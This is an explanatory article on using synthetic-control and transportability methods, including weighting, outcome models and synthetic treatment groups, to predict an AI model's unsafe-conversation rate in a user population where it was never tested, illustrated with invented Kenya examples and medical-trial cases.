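# Using synthetic-control weighting to carry AI safety evaluation results to untested user populations

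## The problem of users who were never tested

An AI safety evaluation measures how often a system does something harmful with particular people, or with text they wrote. The system is then released to other people, for whom the rate may differ. Medicine has the same problem, because a drug trial in one set of hospitals doesn't establish what the drug will do for patients elsewhere. Statisticians have developed methods for carrying a result from one group to another, and some of these approximate the untested group with a weighted combination of the groups that were studied. The weighting idea comes from synthetic control, a technique economists devised to estimate the effects of laws and other one-off events.

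Suppose a company that runs a chat assistant has a new model, the candidate, ready to replace its current one. In Brazil, India and Nigeria, it has randomly assigned users to the current model or the candidate, and a fixed grading procedure has marked each conversation safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of conversations marked unsafe. The company now wants to release the candidate in Kenya, where nobody has used it, and needs to predict the unsafe rate there.

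An average of the three countries' results may not hold in Kenya, because a measurement of a model can depend heavily on who is using it. *RAW* (2026), a study of how refusals affect chat services, compared two pools of conversations with the same fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same platform and through the same interface. Each refusal lowered users' re-engagement by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a pool with a larger share of risky requests. Re-engagement is a commercial outcome and a poor measure of safety, but the model's weights were identical in both pools, so the gap came from the users and what they asked. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists test inputs that represent the deployment among the minimum requirements for any safety claim. The company does not meet that requirement in Kenya because it has not tested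 users there.

### Populations, arms and outcomes

Brazil, India and Nigeria are the source populations, the groups of users with evaluation results. Kenya is the target population, where the company wants a result but has not tested the candidate model. Within each source country, users who got the current model form the control arm, and users who got the candidate form the treatment arm.

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each user, of which at most one can be observed. Y(0) is the outcome with the current model, and Y(1) is the outcome with the candidate. Y is 1 if the conversation is marked unsafe and 0 otherwise, so its average over a group is that group's unsafe rate. The company wants to estimate E[Y(1) | target], the unsafe rate if everyone in Kenya used the candidate. Subtracting E[Y(0) | target] gives the effect of switching models. Most of the medical literature aims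 to estimate this difference, but a release decision may also depend on the candidate's rate itself, since a candidate that halves a very high unsafe rate can still be unfit for release.

"Trial" has a slightly different meaning elsewhere in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves the term for experiments that vary people's access to AI and measure how the people perform. In the Kenyan case, both arms use a model, and the outcome is how the model behaves. The guidelines also warn that a result for one model version and one pool of participants may not hold for others, so a study should name the population it is about. This warning applies to both designs.

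The company is generalising if it reasons from the Brazilians in its trial to all its users in Brazil, because its sample came from that population, and transporting if it reasons from Brazil to Kenya. Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of a cancer doctor, who generalises from a trial in her own clinic and transports from a trial that ran elsewhere. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, draw the same distinction and consider transport generally harder. It is harder because the company can correct a poor sample of Brazilians by drawing a better one, but sampling more Brazilians gives it no data on Kenyans. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to carry causal effects from experiments into a population where researchers can only observe. That licence has to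 come from an assumption about how the populations resemble each other.

The usual one is mean exchangeability: people with the same recorded traits have the same average outcome in the source and target populations. Write X for the recorded traits (age, language and type of request, say) and let a stand for either arm, 0 or 1. Then the assumption is

E[Y(a) | X, source] = E[Y(a) | X, target].

If this holds, the countries differ only in their mix of traits, which statisticians call covariate shift. Kenya's users might include a larger share of students than Brazil's. The company can then give the Brazilian students more weight until the mix matches Kenya's, and use the weighted result as its estimate for Kenya.

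Weighting can mislead when tested and untested users with the same recorded traits get different outcomes, which is called conditional shift. Suppose the company's logs list a user's language as English, but many Kenyan students mix their English with Swahili, and the candidate recognises dangerous requests less reliably in that mixture. Giving Brazilian or Indian students more weight will not reveal this. Degtiar and Rose's doctor has the same problem if the treatment's effect depends on the stage of the cancer, the trial didn't record the stage, and her clinic sees more advanced cases than the trial did.

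Besides mean exchangeability, the method requires overlap, which means that every kind of user in the target must appear in the source data. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent. A two-week experiment covers routine debugging, but after release people start using the agent to migrate whole codebases. Reweighting can adjust for more or less debugging, but it cannot recover the effect on migrations, however large the experiment was. Places can also differ in more than their users' traits. Degtiar and Rose list the setting, the treatment itself and the way researchers measure outcomes, and they observe that most transport methods adjust for differences between people and assume the rest is equal. The company would therefore have to assume that the safety filters are the same in Kenya as in the trials and that the grader works equally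 well on Kenyan conversations.

### California without Proposition 99

Synthetic control addresses the concern that nobody can record every trait that matters. In 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Smoking then fell, but it had already been falling. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimates how much Californians would have smoked without the programme. The rest of the country was a poor comparison because its cigarette consumption was already about 27% higher than California's in 1988 and had followed a different path for a decade.

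The synthetic California was a weighted average of 38 states that had adopted no comparable tobacco-control programme. The weights could not be negative, had to sum to one, and were chosen to make the average resemble California before 1989 in cigarette prices, income, age structure, beer drinking and past cigarette sales. The best match was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut. In 1988 its cigarette sales were 91.6 packs per head, compared with 90.1 in the real California and 114.2 in the average of the 38 states. Sales in the synthetic California tracked those in the real one closely through all nineteen years before the programme, then the two diverged. By 2000, annual sales per head were about 26 packs lower in the real California than in the synthetic one.

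The argument depends mostly on the match lasting nineteen years. Suppose states differ in ways nobody measured, such as attitudes to health, and the effect of these differences on smoking varies from year to year. Abadie and colleagues show that under a model of this kind, a mix of states can follow California over a long period only if it roughly shares California's unmeasured features too. A good match on past outcomes therefore partly makes up for not having a complete list of traits.

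Synthetic control works only where a match exists. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per head of any state in the pool in every year before 1989, so no weighted average of the other states could match it. This failure is visible, which is an advantage of the method. Abadie and colleagues also ran the same analysis on each of the 38 other states as if it had passed the programme. California showed the largest break relative to its earlier fit, a result with a probability of 1 in 39 if the programme had been assigned to a state at random.

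### From years to trial arms

California had the programme, so the unknown was how much people there would have smoked without it. In Kenya, the company may well know how the current model behaves, but it doesn't know what the outcome would be under the new treatment.

This reversal creates a difficulty. In the Californian study, the weights come from outcomes without the programme and apply to later outcomes, also without the programme. For Kenya, the weights would come from outcomes under the current model but apply to outcomes under the candidate. *Synthetic Interventions* (Agarwal, Shah and Shen, 2020) examines when the structure that links groups under control also holds under another treatment. Its answer is, roughly, that whatever makes the groups differ under the new treatment must already show up in how they differ under the old one. *Synthetic Controls with Multiple Outcomes* (2023)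 contains the same warning. A mix that reproduces a group's untreated outcomes may not reproduce its treated ones unless the factors behind the untreated outcomes also determine the effect of the treatment. For example, a mix of countries could match Kenya under the current model because people there ask for medical advice about as often as Kenyans do. If the candidate goes wrong mainly when it uses a new browsing tool, that match would not help predict how often it goes wrong in Kenya.

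Sometimes the structure does hold. Agarwal and colleagues used data from an online retailer that had sorted its customers into 25 groups of about 10,000 and randomly offered people within each group a discount of 0, 10, 30 or 50%. This made 100 small experiments, each with eight daily averages of customer engagement. They gave their estimator the full-price results for all 25 groups and the results of each discount for only eight or nine groups, and hid the other 50 results. For the median hidden result under each discount, the estimator's squared error was at most 2% of the squared error from averaging the results they hadn't hidden for that discount.

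That score is impressive, but the test conditions were favorable. Each daily figure was an average over about 2,500 customers, and two underlying patterns accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data. Unsafe conversations are usually rare, and nobody has shown that so few patterns explain how they vary between populations.

*Constructing Synthetic Treatment Groups without the Mean Exchangeability Assumption* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) takes this step in its simplest form, using trial arms where synthetic control uses time periods. In an AI safety evaluation, the period before the programme corresponds to the current model, and the period after it corresponds to the candidate model. A synthetic treatment group is a weighted mix of source treatment arms that stands in for the target's missing treatment arm.

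This adaptation of synthetic control lacks the long history of data that the California study had. In an invented example, the current model has 4 unsafe conversations per thousand in Brazil, 8 in Nigeria, 12 in India and 8 in Kenya. An even mix of Brazil and India matches Kenya perfectly, and so does Nigeria on its own. If the candidate model's rates are 3 in Brazil, 9 in Nigeria and 6 in India, the even mix predicts 4.5 for Kenya, while Nigeria alone predicts 9. The control arms give no reason to prefer either match. Nineteen years of data, as in California, would have exposed most false matches. Zhang and colleagues warn that matching on averages may go wrong when there are many populations and only one earlier period.

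### What the company knows about its new users

Whether the company can begin any of this depends on what data it has about Kenya. "New users" covers three situations that call for different methods.

**The current model's outcomes are on record.** The assistant already runs in Kenya, and the company has graded conversations with the current model, along with data on some of the users' traits. Only the candidate model is untested on these users. The company can build a synthetic treatment group because there is a Kenyan control arm to match. It can also weight by traits, or use a method that assumes less than full mean exchangeability. This method assumes that people with the same traits see the same average change between the two models, whatever their starting level, and adds that change to the known Kenyan rate. It can fail badly with rare events. For example, applying a fall of 6 per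 thousand where the current rate is 4 per thousand gives a rate below zero.

AI evaluation also has an option that drug trials lack, because a model can answer a message without anybody seeing the answer. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluations, in which the current and candidate models both run on the same live inputs and users see only the current model's response. A company can also use replay, which means feeding stored conversations to the candidate and recording its next response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour rates for several GPT-5 models from samples of real traffic. Where these methods are possible, they are a serious alternative to a synthetic treatment group because they test the candidate on the Kenyan users' own messages.

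**Only the users' traits are on record.** The assistant has never run in Kenya, but the company has a waiting list or a market survey. The company can still use weighting, or a model that predicts outcomes from traits, provided that mean exchangeability and overlap hold. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) describes a method that needs only summaries from the target population, such as averages, rather than individual records. However, the number of published figures limits how much detail the method can use in describing how the populations differ. The company cannot build a synthetic treatment group, because there are no Kenyan outcomes for the weights to match.

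A developer who releases a model on the open internet with no data on who will use it cannot apply any weighting method. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the target population may differ from the source populations in arbitrary ways, even infinite source data doesn't help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that an assumed probability distribution over all possible messages is not, on its own, evidence about deployment, and that regulators should have developers state which populations, languages, tasks and model versions their tests cover. The developer can report results within those limits or collect data on its users.

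### Has anyone tried this on AI?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply synthetic treatment groups to AI safety evaluation. The retailer's discounts are probably the closest commercial case. *Distributional Treatment Effect Estimation across Heterogeneous Sites via Optimal Transport* (2025) develops a related method that learns a transformation from one site's control group to another's, then applies the same transformation to the treatment group.

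Two papers bring the older methods closer to AI. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses weights to test predictive models on a changed population, and notes that the weights do not account for changes in how outcomes relate to the recorded traits. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) works through an illustrative case in which generative AI helps inexperienced participants and makes no difference to experienced ones. In that case, the result cannot be applied to people more experienced than anyone in the sample.

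Even in medicine, carrying study results over to untested populations is a new practice. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation*, a review of the literature up to July 2023, screened 458 records and found six studies that had transported an estimate of a treatment's effectiveness or safety to a real-world population. Five of the six used weighting. Only one assessed how likely its assumptions were to hold and what would follow if they failed.

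## Weighting by recorded user traits

If the company knows how often the candidate model goes wrong with each kind of conversation in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and how common each kind is in Kenya, it can multiply the two for each kind and add up the results to estimate how often the model would go wrong in Kenya. The standard transport methods are all versions of this sum. They differ mainly in how they handle too many kinds of conversation to count separately.

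*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual approach for medical researchers. It uses outcomes only from the trial and takes only a sample of people's traits from the target population. When Kenya is the target, the calculation therefore includes no Kenyan outcomes that could correct the estimate.

### How trial results give a rate for Kenya

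Write p_T(x) for the share of target conversations with traits x, and p_S(x) for the share in the sources. The rate the company wants is an average over the kinds of conversation found in Kenya:

E[Y(1) | target] = Σ p_T(x) × E[Y(1) | X = x, target].

The company can find out p_T(x), but it has never observed the other term. Mean exchangeability lets it substitute the source rate for the same kind of conversation. Random assignment then lets it read that rate off the treatment arm, because chance alone decided who got the candidate. What remains is a formula made entirely of things the company can measure:

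E[Y(1) | target] = Σ p_T(x) × E[Y | X = x, source, candidate].

Statisticians call this step identification. It determines whether unlimited data of the same kind would be enough to answer the question. The step requires overlap because the last term is undefined for traits that nobody in the trials had.

Randomisation satisfies the conditions within the trial, but Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability between trial and target "a strong and untestable assumption". Kenya shows how strong it is, because nobody in the trials was there and overlap therefore fails if x includes country. According to the tutorial, results from a trial confined to certain places can still apply to people elsewhere if place doesn't matter once the other traits are known. To apply the results to Kenya this way, the company would have to assume that a Brazilian student and a Kenyan student who send the same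 type of request in the same language run the same average risk.

Taking part in a trial can also change outcomes, for example through extra monitoring. Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) show in *Comparing randomized trials* that two trials can meet the usual transport conditions and still disagree for this reason. Testers who know they are in an experiment might push a chat model harder than ordinary customers do. If that adds the same number of percentage points to the unsafe rate in both arms, the estimated difference between the models is still correct, but the candidate's estimated rate is too high.

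### Three estimators

In an invented example, every conversation is either ordinary or a crisis chat, in which the user seems to be in danger. Under the candidate, the unsafe rate is 1% for ordinary chats and 6% for crisis chats. The source mix is 90% ordinary and 10% crisis, so the overall rate is 1.5%. In Kenya the mix is 60% ordinary and 40% crisis. If each kind of chat has the same unsafe rate there as in the sources, the Kenyan rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%.

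**Weighting** counts each source conversation more or less heavily, according to how common its kind is in the target:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

estimate = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over the treatment arm.

An ordinary chat gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and a crisis chat gets 0.4/0.1 = 4. In a treatment arm of 10,000 conversations, 90 of the 9,000 ordinary chats and 60 of the 1,000 crisis chats are unsafe. After weighting, they count as 60 and 240, or 300 in 10,000 (3.0%). With many traits, nobody can tabulate the shares. In *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025) instead pool the source and target records and fit a logistic regression that predicts which group a record came from. They rescale the resulting odds for the sizes of the two samples and use them as the weights.

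**Outcome modelling** leaves the source conversations unweighted. The company fits a model m(x) that predicts the unsafe rate from the traits, using the treatment arm, and then applies it to the target sample:

estimate = average of m(x) over the target sample.

Here the model would learn 1% and 6%, and averaging those over the Kenyan mix gives 3.0% again.

**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its mistakes:

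estimate = average of m(x) over the target sample + weighted average of Y − m(x) over the treatment arm.

If the outcome model wrongly predicts 1.5% for every chat, its average for Kenya is also 1.5%. That prediction is 0.5 points too high for ordinary chats and 4.5 points too low for crisis chats, so the weighted correction is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 3.0%. If the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right, the errors average out to zero and the estimate is still 3.0%. The name refers to the fact that only one of the two models has to be right. The method offers no protection if exchangeability fails, because both models rely on the same source outcomes.

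All three need a sample of traits that represents the target. A waiting list may be a poor source, since people who sign up early are rarely typical. It would also reveal ages and languages but not the share of crisis chats, which the company can learn only from what Kenyans write. The company has to classify each chat from the user's first message, before the model replies, because the candidate's replies could otherwise change which chats count as crises.

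### What weighting costs in precision

The 60 unsafe crisis chats supply four fifths of the weighted estimate. Statisticians summarise this kind of dependence with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would carry about the same information:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the effective sample size is 10,000² / (9,000 × 0.67² + 1,000 × 4²), or about 5,000, half the actual number of conversations. Even this overstates the estimate's precision, because the formula assumes that outcomes vary about equally in every group, and unsafe outcomes vary more among crisis chats. The standard error, calculated directly, is 0.31 percentage points, the same as about 3,000 conversations sampled in Kenya would give. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2.4% to 3.6%.

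Dahabreh and colleagues compared the variance of these estimators in simulations. With 200 people in the trial and strong selection into it, the weighted estimate of the treatment effect had a variance of 4.45. Rescaling the weights, as in the formula above, cut this to 1.13. The variance was 0.08 for outcome modelling and between 0.15 and 0.26 for the doubly robust estimators. However, every model in those simulations had the correct form, which is the easiest case for outcome modelling. Boughdiri and colleagues simulated a curved relationship between traits and outcomes and fitted a straight line to it. Outcome modelling was then badly biased, while their recommended doubly robust estimator was not. The doubly robust estimator is therefore a sensible default for a company that doesn't know the shape of the relationship.

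Dahabreh and colleagues also applied all three methods to a trial comparing heart surgery with medical therapy, in which many eligible patients had refused randomisation. For those who refused, the estimated ten-year risk of death with surgery was 18.2% by weighting, 18.9% by outcome modelling and 18.7% by the doubly robust method. The choice of statistical model therefore made little difference, but this agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three estimates would be wrong if the patients who refused differed in some way nobody recorded.

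### When the same kind of chat carries a different risk

Now suppose crisis chats in Kenya really have an unsafe rate of 12%, perhaps because the candidate sends people to helplines that don't operate there. The true Kenyan rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%. The estimate stays at 3.0%, since neither the source outcomes nor the Kenyan mix has changed. The weights look as reasonable as before, but the interval from 2.4% to 3.6% excludes the true rate. More trial data would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

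Several source populations allow a partial check. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis*, point out that if exchangeability holds between every trial and the target, it must also hold among the trials. Crisis chats under the candidate should then have the same unsafe rate in Brazil, India and Nigeria, apart from chance. A rate of 12% in Nigeria and 6% in the other two would show that an assumption had failed, but not which one. Matching rates would be encouraging, but Kenya's rate could still differ.

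The way conversations entered the test data can cause the same trouble. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study when a predictive model learned from a selected sample holds in the full population. The best possible model still holds if selection depended only on the recorded inputs or subgroup, but its predicted rates no longer match the population's if selection depended on the outcome. If a company built its evaluation partly from chats users had reported, it would have too many unsafe chats within each kind, and weighting by kind would not correct the excess.

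If the current model already runs in Kenya, the company can check the method more directly by transporting the current model's rate too and comparing the result with the rate on record. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (Robertson, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a large American trial of lung cancer screening. It used 51,274 trial participants and a national survey sample of 951 people who met the main entry criteria, and adjusted for demographic traits, smoking history and illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. In the trial's control arm, 6.8% of people died within six years. The adjusted prediction for the national population was 8.7%, while the observed figure was 15.0%.

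Adjusting for more than a dozen sensible traits closed only about a quarter of the gap. The more likely reason for the rest is that people who join trials are healthier in ways the recorded traits miss. Differences in screening are a less likely reason, because although the control arm received chest X-rays and the national sample received no screening, an earlier trial found no difference in mortality between those two options. An AI company should expect similar unrecorded differences if its testers are volunteers.

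### Carrying over the effect instead of the rate

Robertson and colleagues' remedy is to assume less than mean exchangeability. Among people with the same traits, only the effect of the treatment has to match:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, source] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, target],

or the same statement with a ratio in place of the difference. The company then needs to record only the traits that alter the effect, which may be a much shorter list than the traits that alter the outcome.

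Estimating the candidate's own rate in the target population under this assumption also requires the target's outcomes under the old model. Without them, the assumption gives only the difference between the two models, as Dahabreh and colleagues show in their work on several trials.

The extra data needed to carry over an effect adds noise. In *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the psoriasis drug etanercept with a placebo by combining two trials, neither of which had tested both. To carry over the effect, they used a third drug that appeared in both trials. They estimated a difference of about 50 percentage points in the share of patients whose symptoms improved by at least 75%, whether they assumed that average outcomes or effects carried over between the trials. The standard errors were always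 larger when they assumed that effects did.

Deciding which effect carries over is harder. Suppose the current model's unsafe rate in the sources is 2% in ordinary chats and 12% in crisis chats, and the candidate halves both. In Kenya, the current model's rates are 2% and 24%. The three assumptions then give very different predictions for the candidate's rates there.

| What matches the sources | Crisis chats in Kenya | All chats in Kenya |
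|---|---|---|
| The candidate's rate | 6% | 3.0% |
| The ratio between the models | 12% | 5.4% |
| The difference between the models | 18% | 7.8% |

If two groups start with different rates, a treatment can have the same risk ratio and the same risk difference in both only if it has no effect. In medical data, the ratio is often the more stable of the two. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level in both mild-risk and moderate-risk patients. The drugs prevented 6 strokes per thousand in the first group and 80 in the second, so applying one group's difference to the other would be wrong by a factor of about thirteen.

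Colnet and colleagues nevertheless find the difference generally easier to carry over, because it is the only common measure that can separate the treatment's effect from the starting risk across a wide range of settings. For yes-or-no outcomes, they say the choice of measure depends on how the treatment works. They model a harmful treatment as Russian roulette. One round with a six-chamber revolver kills a sixth of those who would otherwise have lived, whatever their health, so the ratio of survival rates stays constant. If a treatment prevents a fixed share of bad outcomes, the ratio of risks stays constant.

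A new AI model can prevent some failures while introducing others. Suppose a candidate model avoids half of the current model's failures, but a new tool makes 1% of the previously safe chats unsafe. In a population where the current failure rate is 24%, the candidate's rate is 12.8%, or about half. Where the current rate is 2%, the candidate's rate is also about 2%, so there is almost no improvement. No single ratio or difference would describe the change across populations. Medical researchers can check many past trials of similar drugs to see whether the ratio or the difference has been steady, while an AI company may have only a few releases to compare.

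Another defect of the odds ratio, a common measure in medical papers, is that its overall value can change with the mix of groups in a population, even when it is the same within each group. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a treatment multiplies the odds by 0.25 in each of two groups, cutting the risk from 20% to 5.9% in one and from 80% to 50% in the other. The overall odds ratio is 0.39 if the population is split evenly between the groups, and 0.33 if 90% of it is in the lower-risk group. Chandler and Ishak (2026), in *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*, warn that overall odds ratios generally depend on the population in this way, even when the same traits alter the effect of every treatment under comparison. The problem is slight when events are rare, because the odds ratio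 is then close to the ratio of risks. It matters more for test sets built to provoke failures, where unsafe rates can be high.

Boughdiri and colleagues avoid this problem by applying each subgroup's effect to that subgroup's old rate in the target, then converting the results back into ordinary rates before averaging them. This works for differences, ratios and odds ratios. In their simulations, when only the effect carried over, the older estimators were accurate for the difference but not for the ratio or the odds ratio. For real patients with brain injuries, however, they used only estimators that assume mean exchangeability, because effects within subgroups are hard to estimate from real data.

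Sometimes the company has only a published overall ratio. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026), which concerns breast cancer therapy, explains that using such a ratio requires assuming it does not vary with any trait, measured or unmeasured, whose distribution differs between the trial and the target. If it does vary, the trial has to report a separate ratio for each group.

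The lung screening study shows how much the choice between carrying over the rates and carrying over the ratio can matter. In the trial, the ratio of deaths with low-dose CT screening, the newer method, to deaths in the control group was 0.92. Adjusting to the national mix of traits left it at 0.92 under either assumption. But carrying over the rates gave a risk of 8.0% with CT screening, and carrying over the ratio gave 13.7%. Robertson and colleagues consider the second figure far more reasonable because it starts from the observed 15.0%, which is correct by construction because they took it directly from the survey. The ratio in the national population remains an assumption, since nobody in the survey had received CT screening.

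### Users with no counterpart in the trials

Every method so far needs overlap. Suppose a tenth of Kenyan conversations use a voice feature that no source country had, and the candidate's unsafe rate in the other nine tenths is 3%. The overall rate is 2.8% if the unsafe rate in voice conversations is 1%, and 5.7% if it is 30%. The trial data and the list of Kenyan traits are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only those returns the same number for both and is wrong for at least one.

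The formulas don't always make it obvious that the source data has no voice conversations. The weight for voice would be 0.1 divided by zero, but there is no source conversation to assign it to. Rescaling spreads the weight over the other conversations, and the software reports a rate for Kenyans who type. An outcome model may produce a figure for voice by extrapolating from text, but that figure depends on the analyst's choice of outcome model. Knowing the current AI model's rate for voice isn't enough, because the change in that rate between AI models is also missing.

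Pooling trials can fill some gaps. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of one trial that enrolled patients with mild disease and another that enrolled patients with severe disease. Together, the trials cover a target population that contains both, though neither does alone. Each kind of Kenyan user therefore has to appear in at least one of the three source countries. If a kind of user appears only in Brazil, however, the company can't check the Brazilian rate for those users against a second country.

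A group that is present but rare causes nearly as much trouble. If crisis chats made up 1% of the source conversations instead of 10%, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall from 5,000 to about 600. At 0.1%, the effective sample size would be about 60. The company would then have ten crisis chats to represent 40% of Kenyan traffic, and if 6% of crisis chats are unsafe, it should expect fewer than one unsafe chat among the ten.

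*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) describes a medical case of this kind. A meta-analysis combined 11 trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, in people with kidney disease. Only 6% of the participants were African American, and seven of the trials enrolled none. The pooled result gave little information about African American patients, whose kidney disease more often comes from high blood pressure and who generally respond better to other drugs.

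Recording more traits makes exchangeability easier to believe but overlap harder to achieve. Twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million kinds of user, most of which will appear in no trial. The company therefore has to leave out traits it believes don't matter, though the data can't fully establish which those are. If a trait does matter and also kept people out of the trial, Dahabreh and colleagues restrict the target to people who could have taken part. The company would then have an estimate for the Kenyans who type but none for those who use voice.

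## Building a synthetic treatment group from several trials

Suppose a candidate model repeats half of the current model's failures and also fails in 1% of the conversations that the current model handles safely. Neither the ratio nor the difference between the two models' failure rates is then constant across populations, so the company can't carry either one over. But the two shares, 50% and 1%, may be the same everywhere. If they are, the company can predict the candidate's failure rate in Kenya from the current model's rate there, even when Kenyans and Brazilians with the same recorded traits face different risks. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of stability to construct a synthetic treatment group.

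Their method needs the traits that weighting uses, plus both arms of a randomised trial from every source and graded Kenyan conversations with the current model. With this extra data, the company doesn't have to list everything that makes Kenyan conversations riskier, because some of it already shows up in the current model's unsafe rate.

### Matching Kenya with Brazil and India

Take only two sources and no recorded traits. In this invented example, the company has the following unsafe rates.

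| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2% | 1.98% |
| India | 10% | 5.90% |
| Kenya | 8% | not tested |

The candidate's failure rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.98% in Brazil and 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1% = 5.90% in India. The company doesn't know this breakdown. It sees only the totals in the table, where the candidate looks no better than the current model in Brazil but cuts failures by 41% in India. Applying Brazil's ratio to Kenya would give 7.92%, while India's would give 4.72%.

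The company instead looks for a mix of Brazil and India whose control arms match Kenya:

w × 2% + (1 − w) × 10% = 8%, so w = 0.25.

It then applies the same weights to the treatment arms:

0.25 × 1.98% + 0.75 × 5.90% = 4.92%.

This is correct, since 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 1% is also 4.92%. The weights work because the current model would fail in 8% of the conversations in the mix, as it does in Kenya, and the candidate repeats half of those failures in every country. Pooling the two countries equally gives 3.94%, which would be right for a country where the current model's failure rate is 6%.

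### The transition and mixture assumptions

The general method depends on two assumptions. The transition assumption is that people with the same traits and the same outcome under the old treatment have the same expected outcome under the new one, whichever population they come from:

E[Y(1) | Y(0) = y, X = x, source i] = E[Y(1) | Y(0) = y, X = x, target].

In the example, both sides equal 50% for conversations that go wrong with the current model and 1% for the others. Mean exchangeability conditions only on people's traits, while the transition assumption also conditions on Y(0). Zhang and colleagues argue that this can make the transition assumption more believable. Patients with similar traits and similar results under the old treatment probably have similar health and access to care, including aspects that nobody recorded. However, either assumption can hold when the other fails.

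The mixture assumption is that some weighted mix of the sources' control arms reproduces the target's control outcomes among people with traits x:

Pr(Y(0) ≤ y | X = x, target) = Σ wᵢ(x) × Pr(Y(0) ≤ y | X = x, source i).

The weights can differ from one kind of user to another. Kenyan students might resemble Brazilian students, for instance, while older Kenyans resemble older Indians.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mixture assumption with hospitals that test a drug for high blood pressure. Each hospital treats a different mix of children, working-age adults and elderly people. If blood pressure has the same distribution within each age group everywhere, every hospital's overall distribution is a mixture of the same three age-group distributions, and with enough hospitals, some combination of them will usually reproduce the target population's distribution. Differences between sources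 are a reason to doubt mean exchangeability, but they help here because three hospitals with identical age mixes could reproduce only that mix.

An unsafe rate contains much less information than a distribution of blood pressures. Matching only Kenya's 8% treats a country with many crisis chats the same as one with many requests for malware. The company could grade failures by type and require the mix to reproduce the share of each type. This stricter match generally needs at least as many source countries as possible grades, including "safe".

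### Why the weights carry over

The proof is short. Write m(y, x) for the expected outcome under the candidate among users with traits x whose outcome under the current model is y. By the transition assumption, m is the same function in every population. The target's average under the candidate is then

E[Y(1) | x, target] = Σ_y m(y, x) × Pr(Y(0) = y | x, target).

The mixture assumption lets the company replace the last term with a mix of the sources:

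= Σ_y m(y, x) × Σ_i wᵢ(x) × Pr(Y(0) = y | x, source i).

Changing the order of the sums gives

= Σ_i wᵢ(x) × Σ_y m(y, x) × Pr(Y(0) = y | x, source i).

The inner sum is now the average outcome under the candidate in source i, so

E[Y(1) | x, target] = Σ_i wᵢ(x) × E[Y(1) | x, source i].

Random assignment lets the company estimate each source's average from its treatment arm. The company then averages the result over the traits of Kenyan users to get the overall rate.

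The company doesn't need to know m, because the proof requires only that m exists and is the same everywhere. Earlier methods estimated the transition probabilities first and then applied them to the target, which works for yes-or-no outcomes. But a continuous outcome such as blood pressure would add a separate unknown for every possible reading, and no trial gives the same patient both treatments at once.

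The final formula can also be right when both assumptions are wrong. If mean exchangeability holds, users with traits x have the same average outcome under the candidate in every country. If that average is 3%, then 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 3% is 3%, and so is any other combination with weights that sum to one, however badly it matches the control arms. Switching to a synthetic treatment group therefore doesn't introduce a bias if mean exchangeability holds, although uneven weights will usually make the estimate noisier than simple pooling would.

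### A straight line through the sources

For a yes-or-no outcome, the transition assumption has a consequence that a company can check. Let p be the current model's unsafe rate in some population. The candidate's rate there is

50% × p + 1% × (1 − p) = 1% + 0.49 × p.

On a graph with the current model's rate on the horizontal axis and the candidate's rate on the vertical axis, every population must therefore lie on one straight line. Brazil and India determine the line, and building the synthetic treatment group amounts to reading the candidate's rate off that line at 8%, Kenya's rate under the current model.

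Any two points lie on a line, so testing whether the relationship is linear requires a third source. If it is linear and the current model's rate in Nigeria is 6%, the candidate's rate there should be 3.94%. With 10,000 conversations in every arm, chance alone could move Nigeria's result about half a percentage point off the line, so the company could detect only larger departures.

The check also applies to the earlier example in which Nigeria alone and an even mix of Brazil and India both matched Kenya's control arm but gave very different predictions. No straight line passes through those three countries' rates, so unless the difference is due to chance, the transition assumption is false and the company should trust neither prediction. If the points do lie on a line, the many sets of weights that match Kenya all predict the same rate.

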